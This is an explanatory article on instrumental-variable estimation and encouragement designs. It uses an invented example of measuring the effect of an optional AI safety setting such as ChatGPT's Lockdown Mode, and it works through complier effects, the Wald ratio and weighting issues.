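# What an instrumental-variable estimate says about an AI safety measure when only some deployments respond to the encouragement

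## Encouragement, uptake and the four kinds of deployment

Instrumental-variable estimation is a family of statistical methods for measuring the effect of a treatment when people choose whether to take it. Economists began developing these methods in the 1920s, and statisticians took a strong interest much later, as Imbens (2014) recounts in the review *Instrumental Variables*. The analyst looks for an instrument, which is something that pushed some people towards the treatment but not others, for reasons unrelated to how either group would have fared. The difference the instrument made to outcomes provides information about the treatment's effect.

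Many protections on AI systems are optional treatments. A developer offers customers a filter or a restricted mode, and some of them switch it on. Later, the developer wants to know whether the protection prevents harm. Comparing customers who have it on with customers who have it off is easy but usually misleading, because the two groups differed before anyone switched it on.

Here, a deployment is one customer's or user's installation of an AI system, and a safety measure is an optional protection that can be on or off in a deployment.

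### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a safety measure of this sort. It is a response to prompt injection, an attack in which a third party plants instructions in, say, a web page to try to get the AI system to send the attacker private data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting restricts browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and several other features. OpenAI offered it in February 2026 to customers on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it announced that it was extending the setting to personal and self-serve Business accounts.

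Whether an account had Lockdown Mode on in the spring of 2026 therefore depended first on its plan and the date, because personal accounts could not use the setting in April. Where it was available, users or administrators chose whether to turn it on. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, personal users turn it on in their security settings, while administrators of managed workspaces assign it to members by role. OpenAI recommends it to people who handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, and says that everyone else probably does not need it. The company does not guarantee that the setting stops every leak, so evidence is needed to determine how much it helps.

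It is hard to say in advance which way these choices would bias a comparison. OpenAI aims the setting at executives and security teams, whom attackers have good reason to target. If they turn it on, its users will include more high-risk accounts, and the setting could look useless or even harmful. But the setting most restricts people who rely on live browsing and agents, which also expose them to prompt injection. If these people leave it off, the accounts that have it on will look safe partly because their owners never did anything very risky.

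Adopters can differ greatly from non-adopters before they adopt anything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed software developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI tools. Before adopting any tool, the early adopters were already proposing more code changes per month than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. Anyone who simply compared adopters with the rest would have credited the tools with a lead that existed before adoption. Those were productivity tools, and a safety setting may attract different people, but there is no reason to expect its users to be a random sample either.

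Imbens attributes the difficulty to the difference between chance and choice. The statistical theory of experiments developed from trials in which experimenters assigned fertilisers to plots of land. Economists started from people who choose what suits them. In a model that Andrew Roy published in 1951, everyone can hunt or fish, and each person does whichever brings the larger catch. If one person fishes and another hunts, that is evidence that their abilities differ, even if their recorded characteristics are identical, and adjusting for age or schooling does not remove the difference. Customers who lock down ChatGPT also choose to do so, so they may differ from other customers in ways that such adjustments do not remove.

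### Randomising the push

The cleanest remedy is to randomise the measure itself. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The experimenters controlled which users got the filtering, so they could compare the groups directly.

An AI developer often cannot randomly assign an optional protection. Forcing Lockdown Mode on a random half of accounts would break the agents and connected apps their owners depend on. Withholding it from a random half would deny protection to people who had asked for it. But the developer can let customers choose and randomise who gets a push towards the measure, such as a message, a discount or a changed default. This push is called an encouragement, and a study that uses one is an encouragement design, a term Imbens takes from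 the biostatistician Marvin Zelen.

His main illustration is a study of influenza vaccination that McDonald and Tierney published in 1992. The researchers sent randomly chosen physicians letters announcing the coming flu season and urging them to vaccinate their patients, but did not assign anyone to be vaccinated. They then counted flu-related hospital visits. Software companies use the same method. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* describes opening a new feature to every user and showing a banner for it to a random subset. This suits features that the company has already released to everyone, or features that users can share with each other, for which a group without access would make little sense.

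Researchers have begun to apply instrumental variables to AI, mostly to find out whether it is useful. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, randomly chosen human agents got access to an AI assistant, and the analysis used that access as an instrument for how much they used it. The closest to a safety application is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), which studies the automatic enforcement of rules against violence and incitement in Facebook comments. It uses a fuzzy regression discontinuity, an instrumental-variable method for cases where crossing a cutoff raises the chance of treatment but does not determine it. However, the rules apply to what people write, not to an AI system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes instruments for the effect of automation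 on harm, such as the year in which cloud machine-learning services entered a jurisdiction, but does not use them to estimate that effect.

As of December 2026, searches of the preprint literature have found no instrumental-variable evaluation of an AI safety measure. A developer may well have run one privately or published one somewhere these searches don't cover. For now, illustrating the method on a safety measure requires made-up numbers.

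### Potential outcomes

Three variables describe each deployment. Encouragement, Z, is 1 if the developer pushed the deployment towards the measure and 0 if not. Uptake, D, is 1 if the deployment has the measure on and 0 if it has it off. Y is 1 if the deployment had at least one serious incident in the study period and 0 if not, so the average of Y over a group of deployments is the group's incident rate.

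The theory needs one more idea. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, the paper behind most of the modern treatment, work with two outcomes for every unit. Y(1) is what would happen to a deployment with the measure on, and Y(0) what would happen to the same deployment over the same period with the measure off. These are its potential outcomes. The effect of the measure on that deployment is

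Y(1) − Y(0),

which equals −1 if the measure prevents an incident, 0 if it makes no difference and +1 if it brings about an incident that would not otherwise have occurred. What the developer records is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

in other words the outcome that goes with the deployment's actual setting. The other one never happens. Suppose an account had Lockdown Mode on for six months and leaked nothing. The mode may have stopped an attack, or no attacker may have tried, and no log of that account can settle which. All that remains is to compare averages across different deployments, and then everything depends on which ones the analyst compares.

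This notation assumes that the encouragement affects incidents only through uptake, since Z does not appear in Y(1) and Y(0). It also assumes that one deployment's outcome does not depend on which other deployments have the measure on. That second assumption would fail if attackers gave up on protected accounts and moved to unprotected ones. Imbens cites a real example of this kind of dependence, an experiment with job-training programmes in which the average effect of a programme changed substantially with its scale.

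Uptake can also be partial. A user with Lockdown Mode on can turn it off for a single chat, so an account may have it on for most chats but not all. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a research network that runs field experiments on governance, warns that the standard estimator is biased when units can take part of a treatment. An evaluator has to choose a cutoff for uptake, and the cutoff can be odd. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* counts a developer as an AI user in any month in which the logs show one accepted line from one of the tools. For Lockdown Mode, the natural cutoff is the account-level setting, but that would count an account as protected even if its owner suspended the mode for every risky chat.

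Two differences follow directly from the notation, and a developer who randomised the encouragement can estimate both without further assumptions about who chooses what. The effect of the encouragement, also called the intention-to-treat effect or ITT, is the incident rate among encouraged deployments minus the rate among unencouraged ones, whatever their uptake:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0].

The first stage is the same subtraction for uptake, E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0], where E stands for an average and the bar means "among those with".

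### The four kinds

Uptake also has potential values. D(1) is the setting a deployment would have if encouraged, and D(0) is the setting it would have if not. Each can take two values, so there are four possible combinations, and every deployment has exactly one of them.

| Kind | If encouraged, D(1) | If not encouraged, D(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | on | on |
| Complier | on | off |
| Never-taker | off | off |
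| Defier | off | on |

A message recommending Lockdown Mode can reach four kinds of customer. A newspaper's security desk that switched the mode on the day it became available is an always-taker. A small accountancy firm where nobody had ever opened the security settings, but somebody clicks the button in the message, is a complier. A market-research company that depends on live browsing, and whose staff read the message and delete it, is a never-taker. A defier would be a customer who planned to switch the mode on but decided against it because of the message.

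The word "complier" comes from trials in which people comply, or fail to comply, with their assigned group. It can be misread as meaning a deployment that obeys the law or a usage policy. A hospital that the law requires to keep a filter on will do so with or without the developer's message, so it is an always-taker. A spam operation that openly breaches the developer's terms is a complier if its operator clicks the button in response to the message and would not otherwise have turned the filter on.

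*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) correctly defines compliers by their response to assignment, but then describes them as "those who actually used the AI system". That description causes little error in an experiment like the one in *Generative AI in Action*, where only agents in the treated group had the assistant, so nobody could be an always-taker. It is wrong for any measure that customers can switch on unprompted, because the users then include always-takers, who would have had the measure on whether or not they were encouraged.

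A deployment's kind also depends on the particular encouragement. EGAP points out that phone calls and cash payments can produce different shares of compliers when used to encourage the same treatment. Spotify notes that the same user may be a complier in one experiment and a never-taker in another closely related one. The market-research company that deletes a message might leave the mode on if the developer changed the default. So "the compliers" always means the compliers for this message, sent at this time.

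No record can fully settle a deployment's kind, because the kind is a pair of settings and the developer sees one of them. An encouraged deployment reveals D(1), an unencouraged one D(0). Each combination of encouragement and uptake leaves two possibilities open:

| | Measure on | Measure off |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | always-taker or complier | never-taker or defier |
| Not encouraged | always-taker or defier | never-taker or complier |

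If there are no defiers, two of the cells each contain only one kind of deployment. An encouraged deployment with the measure off must be a never-taker, and an unencouraged one with the measure on must be an always-taker. Compliers are still mixed with always-takers among encouraged deployments with the measure on, and with never-takers among unencouraged deployments with it off. Imbens describes the compliers as a group with no known members, although we know that some units do not belong to it. The developer could send the message to the unencouraged half a few months later and see which deployments respond, but this would identify their kind during the study only if nothing relevant had changed in between. A well-publicised attack, for example, may change how deployments respond.

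The sizes of the groups are easier to estimate. Randomisation gives both halves the same mix of kinds, apart from chance, so the developer can use the share of always-takers seen in the unencouraged half to estimate their share in the encouraged half. In the influenza data, 18.9% of patients whose physicians got no letter were vaccinated anyway, which estimates the share of always-takers. Of the patients whose physicians did get a letter, 69.2% were not vaccinated, which estimates the share of never-takers. If there are no defiers, the remaining 11.9% are compliers. For most patients in that study, then, the letter did not change whether they were vaccinated.

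### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 100,000 deployments, each with an optional safety measure. It picks half of them at random and sends each a message with a one-click switch for the measure. The example assumes that there are no defiers and that the developer learns of every serious incident, and the figures ignore chance variation.

| Kind | Share of deployments | Incident rate without the measure | Incident rate with it |
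|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Compliers | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| Never-takers | 60% | 15% | left open |

The never-takers are the riskiest group because, as seemed plausible with Lockdown Mode, the measure would most inconvenience the customers who do the most dangerous things with the system. The never-takers' incident rate with the measure on is unspecified because none of them has it on in this study.

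Each half contains 5,000 always-takers, 15,000 compliers and 30,000 never-takers. In the encouraged half, the always-takers and compliers have the measure on, so uptake is 40%. Incidents occur in 100 always-takers, 600 compliers and 4,500 never-takers, a total of 5,200 deployments, so the incident rate is 10.4%. In the unencouraged half, only the always-takers have the measure on, so uptake is 10%. The compliers' incident rate there is 8% instead of 4%, so 1,200 of them have an incident instead of 600, and the overall incident rate is 11.6%.

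The developer sees none of the table above. Its logs contain the encouragement, the setting and the incidents, and these sort the deployments into four cells:

| Cell | Deployments | With an incident | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged, measure on | 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% |
| Encouraged, measure off | 30,000 | 4,500 | 15.0% |
| Not encouraged, measure on | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Not encouraged, measure off | 45,000 | 5,700 | 12.7% |

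A developer that assumes there are no defiers can calculate the shares of the other three kinds from the uptake figures, as with the vaccine. It can read the always-takers' 2% and the never-takers' 15% directly from the data, because each comes from a cell that contains no other group. It cannot observe the always-takers' 6% without the measure, because they always have it on. The compliers' 8% and 4% are in the data but mixed with other groups' rates, and estimating the complier effect, the average effect of the measure on compliers, requires assumptions about how the encouragement works.

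Suppose the developer instead compares deployments that have the measure on with those that have it off. Across both halves, 800 of the 25,000 deployments with the measure on had an incident (3.2%), compared with 10,200 of the 75,000 with it off (13.6%). The gap is 10.4 percentage points, which matches the encouraged half's incident rate of 10.4% only by coincidence. This comparison would make the measure appear to eliminate about three-quarters of incidents.

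Most of that gap is selection. The 25,000 users are 10,000 always-takers and 15,000 encouraged compliers, and without the measure 600 of the former and 1,200 of the latter would have had an incident. That is a rate of 7.2%. The measure brought it down to 3.2%, a real and respectable effect of 4 points. The other 6.4 points are the distance between 7.2% and 13.6%, and they would be there if the measure had never existed. In symbols,

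E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]),

or −10.4 = −4.0 + (−6.4). The first term on the right is the effect of the measure on those who have it on, and the second is the selection.

Randomising the message does not help an analyst who still compares deployments with the measure on to those with it off. The gap is 11.5 percentage points within the encouraged half, wider than before, and 10.7 within the other half. Selection can also make a measure look less effective than it is. If the never-takers' incident rate without the measure were 2% instead of 15%, users and non-users would both have an incident rate of exactly 3.2%, and the measure would appear to do nothing even though it had more than halved its users' risk.

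Randomisation protects the comparison between the two halves, which had incident rates of 10.4% with the message and 11.6% without it. Both halves contain the same mix of customers, so customers' own choices do not bias the comparison, and it implies that the message prevented incidents in 600 deployments. A developer deciding whether to send the message to everybody needs this 1.2-point reduction. But the figure greatly understates how well the measure protects a deployment that has it on, because the message changed nothing for seven in ten of the deployments that received it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats the effect of the encouragement and the effect on compliers as answers to different questions, which "should be reported separately".

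## Why the ratio gives the effect on compliers

In the invented example, the encouraged half had 600 fewer deployments with an incident than the other half, and 15,000 more deployments with the measure on. If the message prevents incidents only by getting customers to turn the measure on, and never leads anyone to turn it off, the whole reduction must come from those 15,000 deployments, which are the compliers. Dividing 600 by 15,000 gives 4%, so the measure lowered the compliers' incident rate by 4 percentage points.

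In terms of rates, this calculation divides the effect of the encouragement, −1.2 percentage points, by the first stage, 0.30. The result is the Wald ratio, the simplest instrumental-variable estimate. The developer can calculate it without knowing which deployments are compliers.

### The theorem

Imbens and Angrist proved in 1994 that, under certain assumptions,

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) > D(0)].

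Everything on the left-hand side is in the developer's logs. The right-hand side is the complier effect, because D(1) is greater than D(0) only for compliers. Economists call this effect the local average treatment effect (LATE), and medical researchers often call it the complier average causal effect (CACE).

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- **Independence:** the encouragement is as good as random, so it is unrelated to the settings a deployment would choose and to the outcomes it would have.
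- **Exclusion:** the encouragement affects incidents only through uptake.
- **Monotonicity:** the encouragement turns no deployment away from the measure, so there are no defiers.
- **Relevance:** the encouragement shifts uptake.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) combine independence and exclusion in a single condition and warn that random assignment does not guarantee it. Assigning a message by coin flip makes the two halves alike, but the message can still change customers' behaviour in other ways. Angrist, Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin separated the two assumptions in 1996. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) sets out their list, which also includes the requirement that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's treatment.

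A developer can ensure independence by randomising who receives the message, and can check relevance in its logs. It has to argue for exclusion and monotonicity from what it knows about the message and the customers, although the data can sometimes show that these assumptions are false.

### The proof

Let a, c, n and f be the shares of always-takers, compliers, never-takers and defiers. Let A₁ be the always-takers' incident rate with the measure on, C₀ the compliers' rate with it off, and so on. The incident rate in each half is the average of the four kinds' rates, with each kind counting in proportion to its share:

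E[Y | Z = 1] = a·A₁ + c·C₁ + n·N₀ + f·F₀

E[Y | Z = 0] = a·A₁ + c·C₀ + n·N₀ + f·F₁

The subscripts follow from the definitions of the kinds. Independence lets us use the same shares and rates in both lines. Exclusion makes the always-takers' term identical in both. They have the measure on with or without the message, so a message that affects incidents only through uptake does not change their incident rate. The never-takers' term is also identical in both lines, because they have the measure off either way.

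Subtracting the second line from the first removes the always-takers and never-takers, with no new assumption:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = c·(C₁ − C₀) − f·(F₁ − F₀)

Monotonicity sets f to zero, which leaves c·(C₁ − C₀).

In the encouraged half, the always-takers and compliers have the measure on, so uptake is a + c. In the other half, the always-takers and defiers have it on, so uptake is a + f. Independence makes the shares the same in both halves, so the first stage is c − f. Monotonicity rules out defiers, so f is zero and the first stage is c, the share of compliers. Relevance means that c is not zero, so the developer can divide the difference in average outcomes between the halves by c to get C₁ − C₀, the effect on compliers.

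With the invented numbers, the two lines of the proof look like this, in percentage points:

| | Always-takers | Compliers | Never-takers | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.60 × 15 = 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Not encouraged | 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.60 × 15 = 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Difference | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Dividing −1.2 by 0.30 gives −4. The table does not include the always-takers' rate without the measure or the never-takers' rate with it. The ratio would be −4 whatever those two rates were, so the ratio alone does not show how well the measure would protect the other 70% of deployments.

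Imbens and Angrist give a shorter proof. For each deployment, they multiply the change in uptake, D(1) − D(0), by the effect of the measure, Y(1) − Y(0). The average of these products is the effect of the encouragement on the outcome. The change in uptake is 0 for always-takers and never-takers, 1 for compliers and −1 for defiers. Defiers can therefore cancel out compliers, and the encouragement could appear to have no effect even if the measure helped every deployment.

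Imbens and Angrist discuss three ways around this problem, one of which is monotonicity. Another is to assume that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. If that effect is τ, the ratio is (cτ − fτ)/(c − f), which equals τ whether or not there are defiers. But this assumption makes little sense when the outcome is an incident that either happens or doesn't. The effect on each deployment is then −1, 0 or +1, so for the effect to be constant, the measure would have to prevent an incident in every deployment, cause one in every deployment, or have no effect on any of them. It would be enough for the average effect to be the same among compliers and defiers, but a developer would rarely have grounds for believing that. The third way is to use a group that cannot get the treatment.

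Statistical software usually computes the Wald ratio by two-stage least squares. The first stage uses the encouragement to predict uptake, which in the example gives 0.40 for encouraged deployments and 0.10 for the rest. The second stage fits a line to incidents against predicted uptake. The incident rate falls by 1.2 points as predicted uptake rises by 0.30, so the slope is again −4.

### The compliers' two incident rates

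A fall of 4 percentage points could mean that the measure cuts a 5% risk to 1% or a 50% risk to 46%. To find out which, the developer needs the compliers' incident rates with the measure on and off. It can recover both from the four cells in its logs.

The encouraged deployments with the measure on are a mixture of always-takers and compliers. There are 20,000 of them, and 700 had an incident. In the unencouraged half, only always-takers have the measure on. There are 5,000 of them, and 100 had an incident. Because the developer formed the two halves at random and they are the same size, it can use these counts for the always-takers in the encouraged half. Subtracting them leaves 15,000 compliers, of which 600, or 4%, had an incident.

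The same subtraction works for deployments with the measure off. In the unencouraged half, these are the 45,000 compliers and never-takers, of which 5,700 had an incident. In the encouraged half, they are only the 30,000 never-takers, of which 4,500 had an incident. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves 15,000 compliers, of which 1,200, or 8%, had an incident.

As formulas, the compliers' rates with the measure on and off are

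C₁ = (E[Y·D | Z = 1] − E[Y·D | Z = 0]) / c

C₀ = (E[Y·(1 − D) | Z = 0] − E[Y·(1 − D) | Z = 1]) / c,

where Y·D is 1 only for a deployment that had both an incident and the measure on. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, credit this result to a 1997 paper by Imbens and Rubin. It applies to the whole distribution of outcomes as well as to averages. A developer that grades incidents by severity could work out the compliers' rate for each grade, with the measure and without it. If any of these rates came out clearly negative, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

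So the measure halves the compliers' risk, while the encouragement lowers the incident rate across all deployments by only about a tenth, from 11.6% to 10.4%. With the measure off, compliers have an incident rate of 8% and never-takers 15%. With it on, compliers have a rate of 4% and always-takers 2%. A developer that sees gaps like these between the groups has good reason to doubt that the measure would have the same effect on the other deployments as on compliers.

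A shortcut that medical researchers call a per-protocol analysis looks similar but gives a very different answer. It drops everyone who did not do what their group was supposed to do and compares the rest. Here that means comparing encouraged deployments that have the measure on (3.5%) with unencouraged ones that have it off (12.7%). The gap is 9.2 points, more than twice the true effect, because the first set still includes always-takers and the second still includes never-takers. Papazoglou and colleagues call those who remain in such an analysis "observed compliers", to distinguish them from true compliers.

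A simulation study compared instrumental-variable and per-protocol estimates in scenarios modelled on a trial of a breathing machine for pregnant women with sleep apnoea. When people took either all of the treatment or none, the instrumental-variable estimate of the complier effect was unbiased in every scenario. The per-protocol estimate was unbiased only in some, such as when chance alone determined who failed to comply. When people could take part of the treatment, neither method was always better.

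### When only encouraged deployments can get the measure

Suppose a developer releases a new safety measure to a random half of its deployments and to the rest only after the study ends. Access is now the encouragement. D(0) is 0 for every deployment, because none can turn on the measure without access. That rules out always-takers and defiers, so monotonicity holds by design. Every deployment that turns the measure on during the study is a complier, so the complier effect is the average effect on all deployments that use it.

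According to Imbens and Angrist, earlier results for average effects required a group whose probability of treatment was zero, at least in the limit, and their 1994 theorem was meant to remove that requirement. Zelen's original encouragement design had such a group, because people in the control group could not get the treatment. Workers whose employers don't offer a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan run by employers, are another example, because they cannot join one.

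If the hypothetical developer had withheld the measure from the unencouraged half, the always-takers there would have had it off. Their incident rate would have risen from 2% to 6%, and the half's overall rate from 11.6% to 12.0%. The effect of the encouragement would then be −1.6 points and the first stage 0.40, so the ratio would still be −4. But it would describe more deployments, because the former always-takers would count as compliers. Their use of the measure would depend on whether they had access.

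The ratio is the same in both designs only because, in this example, the measure also lowers the incident rate among always-takers by 4 points. Suppose instead that the always-takers' rate without the measure were 10%. In the original design, where anyone can turn the measure on, always-takers never have it off, so the developer's logs would be the same and the ratio would still be −4. But the effect on always-takers would be −8, and the average effect on all 25,000 users would be −5.6. A developer that reported the complier effect as the effect on users would understate how much the measure protects them.

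The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* equates compliers with the people who used the AI system. This matters because the effect on compliers and the effect on users can differ in trials that include always-takers. Many AI trials will include them, since, as the guidelines warn, AI tools are freely available and people in control groups are likely to use them.

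The guidelines also make the effect of the assignment the primary analysis and the complier effect a "sensitivity check". That is an odd role for the complier effect, because a sensitivity check tests whether a result survives a different but equally reasonable analysis of the same question. The invented developer's −1.2 and −4 are correct answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either result is fragile. The glossary is more helpful. It recommends the effect of the assignment for decisions about deploying a system at scale, when not everyone will take it up. A developer that wants to know how well a safety measure works where customers turn it on should plan to estimate the complier effect from the start.

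### Who the compliers are

Nobody can list the compliers, but the developer can describe them as a group. Their share of deployments is the first stage, which is 30% in the example. The developer can calculate their average characteristics with the same subtraction that gives their incident rates, using a characteristic in place of the outcome. The characteristic must be one the message could not have changed, such as something the developer recorded before sending it.

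To extend the invented example, suppose the developer knows which deployments were using live browsing before the message went out:

| Cell | Deployments | Using live browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged, measure on | 20,000 | 4,500 |
| Encouraged, measure off | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| Not encouraged, measure on | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Not encouraged, measure off | 45,000 | 24,000 |

Subtracting the always-takers in the third row from the first row leaves 15,000 compliers, of whom 3,000 used live browsing. Subtracting the never-takers in the second row from the fourth gives the same numbers. For an incident rate, the two subtractions give different answers, because the first gives the compliers' rate with the measure on and the second gives their rate with it off. For a characteristic fixed in advance, the answers should agree apart from chance, and a large difference would suggest that something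 is wrong.

So 20% of compliers used live browsing, compared with 51% of all deployments. The 4-point reduction comes mostly from customers who did not use live browsing, which exposes a deployment to the most danger. A reader who knew only the size of the reduction might have assumed that it came from typical customers.

The economist Alberto Abadie published a general version of this calculation in 2003. It gives each deployment a weight that depends on its encouragement, its uptake and its chance of being encouraged. When that chance is one half, as here, a deployment counts as +1 if its setting matches its encouragement and −1 if it doesn't. Adding up the four cells gives 20,000 + 45,000 − 5,000 − 30,000 = 30,000, the number of compliers in the two halves together, because the always-takers and never-takers in the mismatched cells cancel those in the matched ones. The same sum over only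 the deployments that used live browsing gives 6,000, or 20% of the compliers.

Such a profile covers only what the developer recorded. Two customers with the same plan, size and browsing habits may differ in how careful their staff are, and that difference may affect both whether they respond to a message and how often they have incidents.

### Encouragement that is random only within groups

The proof assumed that every deployment had the same chance of receiving the message, but a developer may have reasons to vary that chance. Suppose it messages half of its small customers but 95% of its large ones, because it is more worried about the large ones. The encouraged group then has a higher proportion of large customers than the unencouraged group, so a simple comparison of the two mixes the effect of the message with the effect of size. The message is still random within each size group,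 so the proof works there. The developer gets one complier effect for small customers and another for large ones, and has to decide how to combine them.

Słoczyński and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. For each group, let p be its share of the sample, π its share of compliers (the first stage within the group) and V the variance of the encouragement. V is the fraction of the group that is encouraged times the fraction that isn't, so it is largest, at 0.25, when the split is even. The overall estimate is a weighted average of the groups' complier effects, and the weights are proportional to:

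- p × π for the average effect over all compliers. Each group counts according to how many compliers it contains.
- p × π × V for a linear instrumental-variable regression that simply adds the groups as control variables. This is the standard specification.
- p × π² × V for a two-stage least squares regression that also lets the first stage differ between groups.

Only the first of these is the complier effect as the theorem defines it. The other two give extra weight to groups in which the effect can be estimated more precisely. If the measure worked equally well in every group, this weighting would be a sensible way to reduce the margin of error. If it doesn't, the regressions estimate an average across compliers with weights that nobody chose. With the developer's two size groups, V is 0.25 for small customers and 0.0475 for large ones. The standard regression would therefore give each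 small complier more than five times the weight of each large one, although the developer was worried about the large customers.

Słoczyński and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery gave low-income adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Larger households had a better chance of winning, and researchers surveyed people in several waves, so the lottery result is random only among people with the same household size and survey wave. The outcome is the number of outpatient visits in the past six months. In the full sample of 23,441 people, all three methods estimate that Medicaid led to about one extra visit. But for the 58 people in three-person households the estimates are 4.02, 2.79 and 2.27 extra visits. The data are the same in each case, and only the weights differ:

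| Survey wave | Share of the 58 people | Extra visits among compliers | Weight by number of compliers | Weight in standard regression | Weight with separate first stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.07 | 35% | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 45% | 6.00 | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 31% | 5.00 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Estimate | | | 4.02 | 2.79 | 2.27 |

The table contains a small complier profile: people from the first wave are 24% of the sample but 35% of the compliers.

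We can't conclude that Medicaid led to four extra visits for people in these households. Each estimate has a standard error of more than one visit. The reported variances also imply that 25 of the 26 people in the second wave had the same lottery result, so the estimate of six extra visits depends on comparing 25 people with one. It is statistically reasonable for the regressions to give this wave little weight, because its data measure the effect poorly. But the wave contains 40% of the compliers, so an average over compliers has to give it 40% of the weight.

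To get the complier effect, the developer can calculate the message's effect on incidents within each group and average these effects, weighting each group by its size. The developer then does the same for uptake and divides the first average by the second. Słoczyński and colleagues recommend reporting this estimate, at least alongside the standard regression, whenever the encouragement is random only within groups. A better option is to encourage the same fraction of every group, which avoids most of the problem. V is then the same in every group, and the standard regression gives the complier effect.

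A developer that did not randomise at all may have to adjust for many characteristics at once, and then the form of the adjustment matters too. Słoczyński and colleagues reanalyse data on 9,275 people, which Abadie had used to study whether joining a 401(k) makes people more likely to hold a separate individual retirement account. The instrument is eligibility for a 401(k). Employers don't assign eligibility at random, so the analysis controls for income, age, marital status and family size. The standard regression gives an effect of 2.7 percentage points, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. Two estimates of the complier effect are 1.7 and 1.8 points, and neither is significant. When Słoczyński and colleagues controlled for income and age more flexibly, the standard regression estimate also fell to 1.7 points, while the other estimates hardly changed. The original result had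 depended partly on assuming a linear relationship between eligibility and these characteristics.

### Trials of AI systems and partial uptake

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, randomly assigned classes to start using their instructors' AI tools either immediately or a term later. Students' scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. An ordinary regression and two instrumental-variable estimators gave similar results. We would expect this if nearly every class followed its assignment, because dividing by a first stage of 0.95, for example, increases an estimate by only about 5%.

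In this trial, take-up is defined by class rather than by student. Students within a class used the tools very unevenly, and one instructor reported that some used them a lot and the rest only once. The estimate is therefore the effect on a class of having the tools, however unevenly its students use them, and it may be quite different from the effect on a student of using them. The same would be true of a study that counted a whole company as having Lockdown Mode on when its administrator had assigned it to only some of the staff.

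A single unit can also take up a treatment only partly. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, tested a system that recommends how to distribute medicines among health facilities in Sierra Leone. A randomised schedule determined which 5 of the country's 16 districts got it first. Patients' consumption of the medicines rose by an estimated 19% in those districts. Planners could override the recommendations but mostly followed them. The overlap between the system's recommendations and the planners' decisions ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

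The theorem's four kinds are defined for uptake that is either on or off, so they do not directly fit a measure like this one. An analyst can use the overlap itself as D instead of choosing a cutoff. The first stage is then the increase in overlap caused by access to the system. This would be smaller than the overlap itself, because planners would have made some of the same choices without the system.

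With a continuous D, the Wald ratio estimates something else. Suppose a developer measures uptake as the share of a deployment's chats in which the measure is on, and let b be the change in a deployment's risk of an incident as that share goes from 0 to 1. If risk changes in proportion to the share, the ratio is

E[(D(1) − D(0)) × b] / E[D(1) − D(0)].

This is an average of b, weighted by how far the encouragement moved each deployment. A deployment that goes from protecting 20% of its chats to protecting 80% gets three times the weight of one that goes from 20% to 40%. In 1995, Angrist and Imbens worked out the general case, in which risk need not change in proportion to uptake. The ratio is still a weighted average, with more weight on changes in the part of the range where the encouragement moved more deployments. The result is an effect per unit of uptake, so it describes going from protecting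 no chats to protecting all of them, even if no deployment in the study moved that far.

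## Relevance: how much uptake must move when incidents are rare

The theorem's relevance condition requires only that the encouragement shift uptake, so a message that persuades one deployment in ten thousand is enough. Uptake figures alone are sufficient to check this. A developer planning a study also needs to know whether the message will move enough deployments to reveal anything about incidents, which depends on how common incidents are as well as on uptake. A study can therefore easily satisfy the relevance condition and still be useless when incidents are rare.

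### The standard error of the ratio

So far the invented example has ignored chance. The standard error of an estimate measures how far it typically lands from the true value because of chance. If the two groups have n₁ and n₀ deployments and incident rates p₁ and p₀, the standard error of the effect of the encouragement is

SE(ITT) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

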